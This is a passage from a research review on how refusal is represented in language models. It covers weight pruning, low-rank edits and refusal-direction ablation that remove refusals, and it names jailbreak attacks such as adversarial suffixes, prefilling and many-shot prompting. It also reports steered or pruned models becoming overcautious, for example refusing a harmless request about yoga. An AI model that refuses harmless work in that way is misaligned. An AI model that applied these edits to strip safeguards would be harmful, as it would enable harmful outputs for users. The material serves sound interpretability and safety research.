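Refusal might also depend on a pattern spread thinly across a whole matrix, which deleting single weights would miss. Wei and colleagues devised a second method, ActSVD, to look for such patterns. It runs the refusals through the model and collects the outputs WX of a weight matrix W for its inputs X. It then applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the directions in which the outputs are largest and orders them by size. The paper calls these directions ranks, and each matrix in the seven-billion-parameter model has 4,096 of them.

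The team did this once with refusals and once with ordinary answers. If Π_s projects onto the leading directions for refusals and Π_u onto the leading directions for ordinary answers, the altered matrix is

W_new = W − (I − Π_u) Π_s W

where I is the identity matrix. Π_s W is the part of W that produces output along the safety directions. Multiplying by (I − Π_u) strips out anything along the utility directions, and the subtraction removes the rest from W.

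Suppose each output consists of two numbers, the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the utility direction is (1, 0). An output of (3, 4) lies entirely along the safety direction. The operation changes it to (3, 0), keeping the 3 because it lies along the utility direction. But the operation also changes an ordinary output of (5, 0) to (5, −2.4), because the two directions overlap. The method preserves the utility component exactly but can add a component outside the utility direction, so ordinary performance still needs testing.

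### Results on Llama 2 chat

The team gave the altered models the 100 held-out requests plainly, with an adversarial suffix, and five times over with random variation in the answers. In the last case, a request counted as a success if any of the five answers complied. They measured utility as the average accuracy on six tests of reading, science and common sense, on which the original seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.58.

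| Model and removal | Plain requests answered | With suffix | Any of five answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 7B, 2.10% of weights | 70% | 99% | 91% | 0.53 |
| 7B, 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 7B, 6 ranks per matrix | 71% | 97% | 92% | 0.58 |
| 13B, 0.93% of weights | 16% | 92% | 91% | 0.60 |
| 13B, 2.15% of weights | 98% | 97% | 95% | 0.53 |

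The drop in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 is larger than it looks, because guessing would score about 0.375 (three of the six tests offer two answers and the others four). The original model scored 0.205 above that level, and the model that answered 92% of plain requests scored only 0.135 above it.

Resistance to jailbreaks disappeared first, with no measured loss of accuracy. After losing 0.86% of its weights, the smaller model still refused 94% of plain harmful requests but almost none with a jailbreak suffix, though the suffixes had sometimes worked on the original model too. Getting it to stop refusing plain requests as well took removing about three times as many weights, which lowered accuracy.

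The best evidence that refusal is separable comes from the low-rank version. Removing six ranks from each matrix made the smaller model answer 71% of plain requests with no loss of accuracy. The paper's headline figure for this method is about 2.5% of ranks, or up to 100 of the 4,096. Refusal was harder to remove from the larger model without losing accuracy. With 120 of its 5,120 ranks removed, it answered 32% of plain requests at an accuracy of 0.62, and in the version that answered 91%, accuracy fell to 0.52. Because a low-rank change also slightly alters nearly every weight in a matrix, it can show that refusal depends on few directions, but not that it depends on few weights.

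Without the set difference or the projection, removing refusal also damages the model's other abilities. Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing the single most important rank for safety reduced it to 0.38. Refusals disappeared too, but a model this damaged has probably lost the ability to write a refusal or anything else.

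This matters because all the attack success rates come from keyword matching, which can mistake gibberish for compliance. Keyword matching works well on the intact model. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, compared it with a person's labels for 100 of Llama 2's answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous, and found an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But in *Mask2Shield* (2026), a heavily pruned model, which had lost a targeted 10% of its MLP dimensions, gave no valid answer to any of 313 prompts. A keyword rule could have counted every one of those answers as a successful attack. Some of the 92% in the table may also be broken text, since the accuracy tests do not require the model to write anything. The six-rank result is less likely to have this problem, because accuracy did not fall.

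The search over thresholds is a weaker objection. Wei and colleagues tried a wide range of values for p and q and reported the best combinations, apparently judged on the same 100 requests. Choosing the best of many results makes a method look better than it is. But with 100 requests, chance typically moves a rate near 90% by about three percentage points, so the search cannot account for a rise from zero. It does affect how to read the 3% figure, which is the size of the smallest set this search found, because a better method might find a smaller one. These weights are also "few" only relative to the size of the model, since 2.4% of it is about 160 million weights.

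It is also not unusual for a model to depend heavily on a tiny part of itself. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) studied 21 models and found that disabling a few neurons, in some cases only three, could destroy a model's general language ability. Refusal would be different if a model could lose it while keeping its other abilities, so the accuracy column is as important as the attack success rates.

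Wei and colleagues also measured where safety and utility overlap in the network. For each matrix, they took the top 5% of weights by each score and divided the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 weights with 50 in common would give 50/150, or 0.33. The overlap was lower in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, and a similar comparison of ranks gave the same pattern. In Llama 2 chat, refusal is therefore easier to separate from other abilities in the MLP than in attention.

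Information about harm is much more widespread. The team trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. For about half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, and the lowest accuracy for any head was 78%. But deleting the heads with the highest accuracy removed refusal less efficiently than deleting the weights selected by the set difference. This fits Zhao and colleagues' distinction between recognising harm and refusing.

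### Freezing the chosen weights

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, freezing those weights might protect it from later fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples, because these can also weaken refusals. The table shows the attack success rate on plain requests after fine-tuning the smaller model on 10, 50 or 100 examples.

| Share of weights frozen, most safety-critical first | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
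|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only when there were ten training examples. With 100, freezing almost half of the model made no difference, although deleting less than 3% had been enough to remove refusal. These findings are compatible because refusal can depend on the chosen weights even if keeping them unchanged isn't enough to preserve it. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism. For instance, changes in earlier layers could alter the activations that reach the frozen weights, so that those weights no longer respond to a harmful request.

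Other freezing experiments have had better results. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) used the same model and ten examples that give the assistant a new identity. Fine-tuning on these raised the jailbreak rate to 99.8%, but freezing the bottom three layers reduced that to 79.6%, and freezing six reduced it to 1.2%. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) first rewrites the weights in terms of a different set of numbers, then freezes some of those. After training on mathematics, the average attack success rate stayed between 5 and 8%, whether 1% or 50% of the numbers were frozen.

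The experiments froze different weights and used different training data, so they don't directly contradict one another. Freezing six lower layers may have worked better than freezing scattered weights throughout the network because lower layers affect every layer after them. But given the conflicting results, "freezing fails" is too broad a conclusion to draw from the original experiment.

### Newer models

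Wei and colleagues list their reliance on Llama 2 chat as a limitation, explaining that few open models with strong safety training were available. The widest test of newer ones is *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It introduces a score called expected safety impact:

ESI(w) = |σ × ∂S/∂w|

S is the average probability, according to a judge model, that the model's answers to harmful requests are safe. SNIP instead uses the probability of a fixed refusal text. Also new is σ, a standard deviation computed from the model's weights, which estimates how far a weight is likely to move. Qi and colleagues can't compute the gradient directly, because the model picks one word fragment at a time and an all-or-nothing choice has no slope. They therefore replace each chosen fragment with a blend of fragments that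 changes smoothly with the weights.

To test the score, they added random noise to the 1% of weights it ranked highest instead of deleting them. They did the same to the top 1% by SNIP and to a random 1%. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The last three models are mixtures of experts.

| Model | Before | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by ESI |
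|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.0% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 45.9% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 20.1% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

The random column is a control that the comparison on Llama 2 lacked, and it shows that the choice of weights matters a great deal. The scoring is also more convincing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as a success, so broken text would not count. The team used AdvBench to choose the weights and tested on other collections, so the effect doesn't depend on one style of prompt.

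Still, none of these models lost refusal as completely as Llama 2 chat did. The increases in the four Qwen models were only about half as large as in the others, and SNIP raised the rate by only about six points on Qwen2.5 14B. Qi and colleagues used SNIP without the set difference and added noise instead of setting weights to zero, so this is not quite a failure to replicate the earlier work. More importantly, they report no utility scores for the models with added noise. Full compliance requires coherent writing, so these models must have kept some ability, but the experiment cannot show how much. It is good evidence that refusal is sensitive to changes in a small share of the weights, but little evidence that refusal is separable from the model's other abilities.

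The highest-scoring weights may not all come from safety training either. The team ran the same test on the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, which had no explicit safety training and already complied with 55.1% of the requests. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights raised this to 78.5%, so those weights were limiting harmful answers even without that training.

Qi and colleagues also used the ranking to add safety. When they trained only the top-ranked 1% of weights in the base version of Llama 3 8B on refusals, the attack success rate fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% reduced it only to 32.7%, and training the whole model reduced it to 4.0%. A small set of weights can evidently hold most of what refusal training teaches, but ordinary safety training is free to change every weight and may not store refusal in so small a set.

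The ranking also helped with adapting models that already had safety training. Training only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights in Llama 3 8B on mathematics raised its attack success rate from 15.0% to 15.6%, while training a random 10% raised it to 26.1%. Freezing protected this model much better than it protected Llama 2 chat, but it required freezing 90% of the weights.

The location of the important weights depends on the architecture. In dense models, which use all their weights for every word fragment, Qi and colleagues found the highest scores mainly in the value matrices of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, the highest scores were mostly in the MLP experts of the late layers. If this holds generally, a method tuned to one architecture will target the wrong weights in the other.

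Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, reached a different answer for a dense model. They were interested in phones and other devices that store their own weights, where a memory fault or an attacker could alter a few of them. Such a change would affect everything the model did afterwards, including an agent's unmonitored intermediate steps. They again used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, so the study doesn't cover newer models, but it repeats the original experiment with a score like Wanda's. The unmodified model scored 52.2% on a short set of utility tests.

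| Matrices altered | Share of all weights deleted | Plain requests answered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |
| MLP only | 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| Last matrix of each MLP | 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| Attention output only | 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |

The first row closely matches the original finding, including the loss of utility. The third row shows a new result, in which deleting fewer than one weight in 500, all from the last matrix of each MLP, removed about half of the refusals with hardly any loss elsewhere. However, Karamat and Chamon relied on keyword matching and left to future work a comparison of their chosen weights with random weights or the largest ones. They also point out that 0.19% is still millions of weights, whereas a realistic hardware attack would change only a few bits.

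The subtraction step may explain some of the disagreement over where the safety weights are. Safety and utility weights overlap more in the attention matrices than in the MLP, so taking the set difference removes more candidates from attention and makes the MLP look more important. Expected safety impact is computed without this subtraction, so its high scores in the value matrices may partly reflect weights that the model needs for everything.

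### Whether the method finds the same weights each time

If training had stored refusal in a fixed set of weights, different harmful requests should lead to roughly the same set. Li and colleagues tested this with ten collections of requests and refusals, on two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten sets by the number that appeared in at least one. For SNIP, this ratio ranged from 0.28 to 0.46, depending on the model and the thresholds. When they excluded the weights important for utility, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.26. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about linear subspaces.

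These numbers make the sets look less alike than they are, because a weight missing from just one of the ten sets isn't counted as shared. If the ten sets are the same size and the overlap is 0.18, the weights common to all ten could make up about 20 to 69% of each set. Ten random sets, each containing 1% of the weights, would have almost none in common. So the sets share a core of weights, though its size is uncertain, and each set also contains many weights that depend on the examples.

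When each collection covered a single harmful topic, such as drugs, cybercrime or violence, topics closer in meaning gave more similar sets of weights, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. The model may have partly separate weights for refusing different things, or the scores may pick up weights that process the topic itself. Deleting the set found with one topic and testing refusals on another could help distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues compared only the lists of weights, and they caution that their findings do not negate the effects others have obtained by altering the weights.

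## Does refusal depend on a single direction inside the model?

In many open chat models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* showed that removing this direction stops most refusals and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. It tested 13 models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Researchers have since found other directions with the same effects. But in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, no single direction that a researcher tried could remove refusal and leave the output coherent.

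### Projecting out a direction

A direction is a list of numbers, usually several thousand, with one for each activation at a single position in the text. To find the refusal direction, the 2024 team averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

Suppose the activations consist of just two numbers. Harmless requests average (1, 2) and harmful ones (5, 5), so the difference r is (4, 3). It has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The amount of an activation that lies along r̂ is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For (5, 5), that is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. Projecting out the direction means subtracting that amount of it:

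x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

(5, 5) − 7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8)

The harmless average has only 2 units along r̂, and the same operation turns (1, 2) into (−0.6, 0.8). The two averages are now identical, so whatever the later layers did in response to the difference between them should stop. Adding r instead turns (1, 2) into (5, 5), which makes a typical harmless request look like a typical harmful one. Removing the r̂ component preserves information at right angles to it. An activation of (2, 9) has 7 units along r̂, like the harmful average, but it becomes (−3.6, 4.8) and remains distinct from the two averages. In a real model, nearly all the dimensions are at right angles to the refusal direction.

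The same change can go into the weights because of how a transformer builds its activations. Each layer adds its outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. If no matrix that adds to the total can produce output along r̂, the total never contains any. For such a matrix W, the change is

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

For every input, W′ gives the output of W with the part along r̂ removed. Suppose r̂ is (0.8, 0.6) and W has rows (4, −3) and (3, 4). Then W′ has rows (0, −3) and (0, 4). For the input (2, 1), W gives (5, 10), whose part along r̂ is (8, 6), and W′ gives the remainder, (−3, 4). Changing the weights once therefore has the same effect as removing the part along r̂ from the activations every time the model runs.

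This edit resembles the low-rank removal that Wei and colleagues applied to Llama 2 chat, but it removes a single direction instead of several per matrix. Many parts of the network may produce that one direction. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal to the components that produce it. The top ten attention heads accounted for 45% of the heads' contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The MLPs supplied 38% of the whole signal.

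### Refusing without seeing harm

When the 2024 team added r to the activations, models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The model may have represented yoga as dangerous, or it may only have produced the language of refusal and then a reason to fit. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* doesn't settle which, and notes that the direction might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name.

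Zhao and colleagues give reasons to favour the second explanation. In Llama 2, the similarity between their harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, so the two are nearly unrelated. Pushing a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse, so the team distinguished them with the question about harm described earlier, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, only pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer.

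The example of a harmful request is more revealing. When asked whether making a bomb could cause harm, the model answers "Certainly", but pushing it along the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If the direction represented danger, the push should have reinforced "Certainly". It produced "No" instead, even though "No" here means that making a bomb is harmless.

In an online discussion, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues largely agreed, replying that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words that models use to refuse. This makes the test with harmless requests weaker than it looks, because the model was already answering "No", and a push towards negative words could preserve that answer even if the model's judgment of the request had changed.

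Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in a first test but none in a stricter one that also tried random directions of the same size. There is stronger evidence that the two signals are separate than that the harmfulness signal controls a model's judgment.

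Zhao and colleagues also used this separation to build a detector that reads the harmfulness signal regardless of whether the model refuses. Using Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect harmful content. Evidently, some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the information that the request is harmful remains available. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation and trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

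### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent, the method normally used to train a model's weights, instead of taking the average difference. They kept the model fixed and adjusted the direction until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but barely changed its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse.

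They found whole cones of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with coefficients of zero or more:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

With two basic directions at right angles, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. The cone excludes negative coefficients because they would reverse the effect of a basic direction. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in every model it tested, but more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly as the number of dimensions increased. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions.

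Finding several directions that each control refusal does not necessarily mean the model has several refusal mechanisms. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving (3, 5.5). If the first number is set to zero before that layer, the result is (0, 4), so the second number is 4 instead of 5.5. Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in practice: removing the average-difference direction weakened a second refusal direction in later layers, and vice versa.

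They therefore searched for directions where removing one did not change the strength of the others in any layer. They found several. Removing any one of them stopped refusal more often than removing a random direction, though the later ones worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more answers to harmful requests, and removing four worked better than removing the average-difference direction alone. Removing several average differences taken from different layers did not produce this improvement. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism.

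A search over thousands of dimensions might also find directions that block refusal but play no part in the model's normal operation. To check, the team optimised strings of text that successfully suppressed one of the independent directions. The strings led to harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Text input can therefore affect the direction, though the test doesn't show that ordinary requests do. The search also took its target answers from the same model with its average-difference direction removed or added. It therefore trained all the new directions to reproduce the effects of the old one, and may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

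### Different reasons to refuse

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed average-difference directions for 11 types of refusal in three models with seven to nine billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to unrelated. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

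Adding these directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect each time. In Gemma, all 11 raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts to at least 92%, from a baseline set at 50% by design, but in Qwen the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at about 50%. Part of the agreement in refusal rates is a ceiling effect, since the rates can't differ much once the model refuses nearly everything. The main difference was in the wording. The direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human.

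Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. A small core of features was active across all types of refusal, while others were specific to one or a few types. According to the text, removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of 30 to 50% for several other types. This is hard to reconcile with a table in the same paper, which shows that removing this direction turned only 2 to 14% of refused prompts into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types turned 70 to 87% into answers. That supports a shared core and suggests the choice of prompts strongly affects how well a direction works.

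Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the prompts more tightly by writing 213 sets of four that shared a topic and format. In one set, the model should refuse a request for a fictional person's phone number for lack of knowledge, and a request for a real person's private number on safety grounds. Each request had a matching question that the model should answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most similar. Scaled to length 1, each direction therefore has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along their average and 0.32 to 0.39 at right angles to it.

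These similarities are higher than most of those that Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because the prompts were closely matched and the summary figure comes from the best layer. Although the two kinds of refusal share most of a direction, they aren't interchangeable. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%.

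### Where removal falls short

Removing the direction doesn't always remove refusal. By default, Llama 2's prompts begin with explicit safety guidelines. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the 70-billion-weight version with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 63% of requests without that default text and only 4% with it. Something other than the direction probably produced the remaining refusals. In the Qwen models, the default text made little difference.

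Reblitz-Richardson removed the average-difference direction from three newer models and also tested their moral judgment on 48 scenarios.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: before | After | Moral judgment: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60% |

The edit eliminated refusal in two models but reduced it by only about half in Llama. It changed the weights of a single layer, whereas the 2024 experiments changed matrices throughout the network, so part of the difference could come from a weaker edit.

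In a separate test on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson left the weights alone and projected the direction out of the activations after one layer. Refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. All of these responses were coherent. Removing any one of five random directions changed no decisions. The direction clearly affected whether the model refused, but removing it at that layer did not simply turn refusal off.

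GPT-OSS-20B is the strongest counterexample so far. Reblitz-Richardson computed three directions for it: one at the end of the prompt, one at the end of the model's written reasoning and one averaged over the reasoning. Removing the end-of-prompt direction turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing the end-of-reasoning direction turned none. Removing the averaged direction eliminated refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

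One possible reason is that the model can work out whether to refuse as it writes its reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments that harmless requests were dangerous, the model refused all seven requests. If the decision is spread over many steps of text, there may be no single place to intervene. However, the experiment tested only average-difference directions, so it doesn't prove that GPT-OSS-20B has no direction that works. A search like that of Wollschläger and colleagues might find one. Resistance also isn't a general feature of newer models. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove.

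### Side effects and separability

If refusal were fully separable, removing the direction would change nothing else, and on standard tests of ability it changes little. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports results for the largest model in each of five families. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU and on grade-school math moved by at most 1.5 points, and some rose. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, subjects on which a model might well refuse or hedge.

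Part of this loss comes from an imprecise choice of direction. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts captures more than refusal, because the prompts also differ in subject matter. Across seven models, Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing this average-difference direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points. Removing the direction found by their gradient search, which penalised side effects, still lowered scores by an average of 3.1 points.

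Moral judgment in Llama-3.1 is a clearer case of entanglement. Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's moral judgment score by about 15 points, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. The side effect also appeared before the intended one. With the removal at half strength, the score had already dropped by 8 points while the refusal rate was still 90%. To explain this, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between closely matched harmful and harmless requests. Swapping only the part that carries moral content reproduced 85% of the full swap's effect on refusal in Llama, but 43% at the same depth in OLMo-3. Llama's refusals apparently depend on a broader range of moral content, so removing the refusal direction also removes something that moral judgment uses. This explanation is tentative because it rests on three models that differ in many other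 ways.

Side effects can also appear on tasks unrelated to harmful requests. In Fafuła's stock prediction task, which involved no refusals, the altered models were more optimistic than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. A rising market can't explain the gap, because all versions saw the same evidence and the altered ones were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. The altered models were not consistently more confident. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen but fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Both altered models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own predictions.

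The two-number example suggests how this could happen. Projecting out the direction moved the harmless average from (1, 2) to (−0.6, 0.8), because harmless prompts also had some activation along it. If a model uses small variations along the refusal direction for caution in general, removing them could affect decisions unrelated to refusal. Fafuła leaves the mechanism to future work. The uploader's method isn't fully public, and the experiment tested only one task, in Polish. It also didn't include models with a random direction removed for comparison, so the optimism could come from any change to the weights, not specifically from removing the refusal direction.

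## Can removing weights make a model safer?

Deleting a few weights can make a model much less able to write harmful answers, even after someone has disabled its refusals. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in three open models by zeroing about 0.0005% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with eight billion. The altered models also became overcautious. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples brought back some of the lost ability, so the deletion had not erased what the models knew.

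### Keeping the sign of the score

Wei and colleagues scored how much each weight mattered for refusals, ignoring whether deletion would help or hurt. Orgad and colleagues apply the same estimate to harmful answers instead, and they keep the sign:

I(w) = average of w × ∂ℒ/∂w

Here ℒ is the loss on a harmful answer, and deleting a weight w changes that loss by about −I(w). A weight with a negative score helps produce the harmful answer, because deleting it raises the loss and makes the answer less likely. A weight with a positive score suppresses the answer. The table shows three invented weights, each with a value of 0.5, scored on two harmful answers.

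| Weight | Gradient on answer 1 | Gradient on answer 2 | Unsigned score | Signed score | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.15 | −0.15 | Both answers less likely |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Both answers more likely |
| C | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.05 | Answer 1 less likely, answer 2 more likely |

The unsigned score is the same for A and B, and deleting both would achieve nothing. Using the sign, the method can delete weights like A and leave B alone. It then applies the same set difference as Wei and colleagues, keeping any weight that matters for ordinary instructions. The team ignores the sign when identifying those weights, to protect every weight with a large influence on ordinary answers.

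The team disabled the models' refusals, then had the models write the harmful answers. It used 412 requests from AdvBench to score the weights and another 100 to choose the thresholds. The main experiments cover the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

To check the method, one can delete the weights with the most positive scores, which should make a model more harmful. In Llama, this cut the refusal rate from 85% to 6%, while accuracy on the trivia test TriviaQA fell only from 68% to 67%. It took about 2,600 times fewer weights than Wei and colleagues' method, and the two sets had almost no weights in common. Deleting far fewer than the few percent of weights that the earlier method removed can therefore disable refusal, and so can deleting quite different weights.

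### Harmful answers after deletion

The team measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores an answer from 0 to 1 according to the model's willingness to comply and the usefulness of the details. An answer that merely fails to refuse scores low. Most of the test requests came from HEx-PHI, a separate collection, and covered malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. Because the original models refuse most plain requests, the informative tests are those that use a jailbreak. One such jailbreak, prefilling, starts the model's answer with the opening words of a compliant one. On requests from AdvBench, which the team had also used to choose the weights to prune, Llama's score under prefilling fell from 0.55 to 0.04 after pruning.

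The next table gives scores before and after pruning for three other attacks. The many-example attack used requests from HarmBench.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play instruction, request in various languages | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| 256 invented examples of the model complying | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

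Pruning does not always protect the model. With 16 invented examples instead of 256, it gave Llama no benefit, as the pruned model scored 0.25 and the original 0.22.

A harder test disables refusal first and then adds prefilling, so that a lower score cannot come from the model refusing more often. On the AdvBench requests set aside for choosing thresholds, the best settings reduced harmfulness by 92 to 97% and lowered trivia accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The results on HEx-PHI were weaker. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. So deleting weights makes the models less able to give harmful answers even when refusal is disabled, but on unfamiliar requests a determined attacker could still get quite a lot of harmful content from two of the three models.

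StrongREJECT also gives gibberish a low score, and some of the pruned models' answers under this attack were gibberish, such as one letter repeated many times. The team therefore measured coherence separately. On harmful requests with prefilling, coherence fell from 0.96 to 0.75 in the smaller Qwen model and from 0.72 to 0.69 in Llama. On trivia questions, it hardly changed in either model. The damage is specific to harmful topics, but part of the improvement comes from incoherent answers.

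### Checking that the choice of weights matters

Orgad and colleagues ran the control that Wei and colleagues' study lacked. They deleted random weights, matching the chosen ones in number and magnitude within every matrix, and saw no noticeable change in harmfulness or utility. They also tried keeping the chosen weights and deleting the next-ranked ones. This reduced harmfulness, but by less than deleting the chosen ones did, especially in the Qwen models when refusal was disabled.

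Another control tested whether the method could cleanly remove any ability it targeted. When the team deleted the weights that scored highest for answering trivia questions, the quality of harmful answers fell roughly in step with trivia accuracy. This shows that the method can't separate every ability from the others, but factual recall is a very broad ability that harmful answers also need. A narrow one, such as giving cooking instructions, would be a fairer comparison, and the team accepts that other separable abilities may exist.

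Removing weights found from one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, removing those found from malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. For each pair of categories, the team scored weights using requests that belonged to one category but not the other, then tested the model only on the other. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia. This supports the paper's claim that different harms share a mechanism, at least when the models answer requests they would normally refuse.

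These weights are few but spread across the model's layers. Deleting the refusal weights found with Wei and colleagues' method from only five to seven consecutive layers was enough to disable refusal. The team found no similarly short stretch for harmful answers. In Llama, deleting the weights from half of the layers reproduced the full effect, but in the Qwen models even the best half did not.

### Recognising harm and answering harmless questions

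Zhao and colleagues had found separate signals for recognising harm and for refusing, so a model might also lose the ability to write harmful text but still be able to recognise harmful requests and explain why they are harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. Llama still identified essentially all harmful requests, and the quality of its explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the smaller Qwen model, detection of harmful requests fell from 99% to 90% and explanation quality from 5.0 to 3.9.

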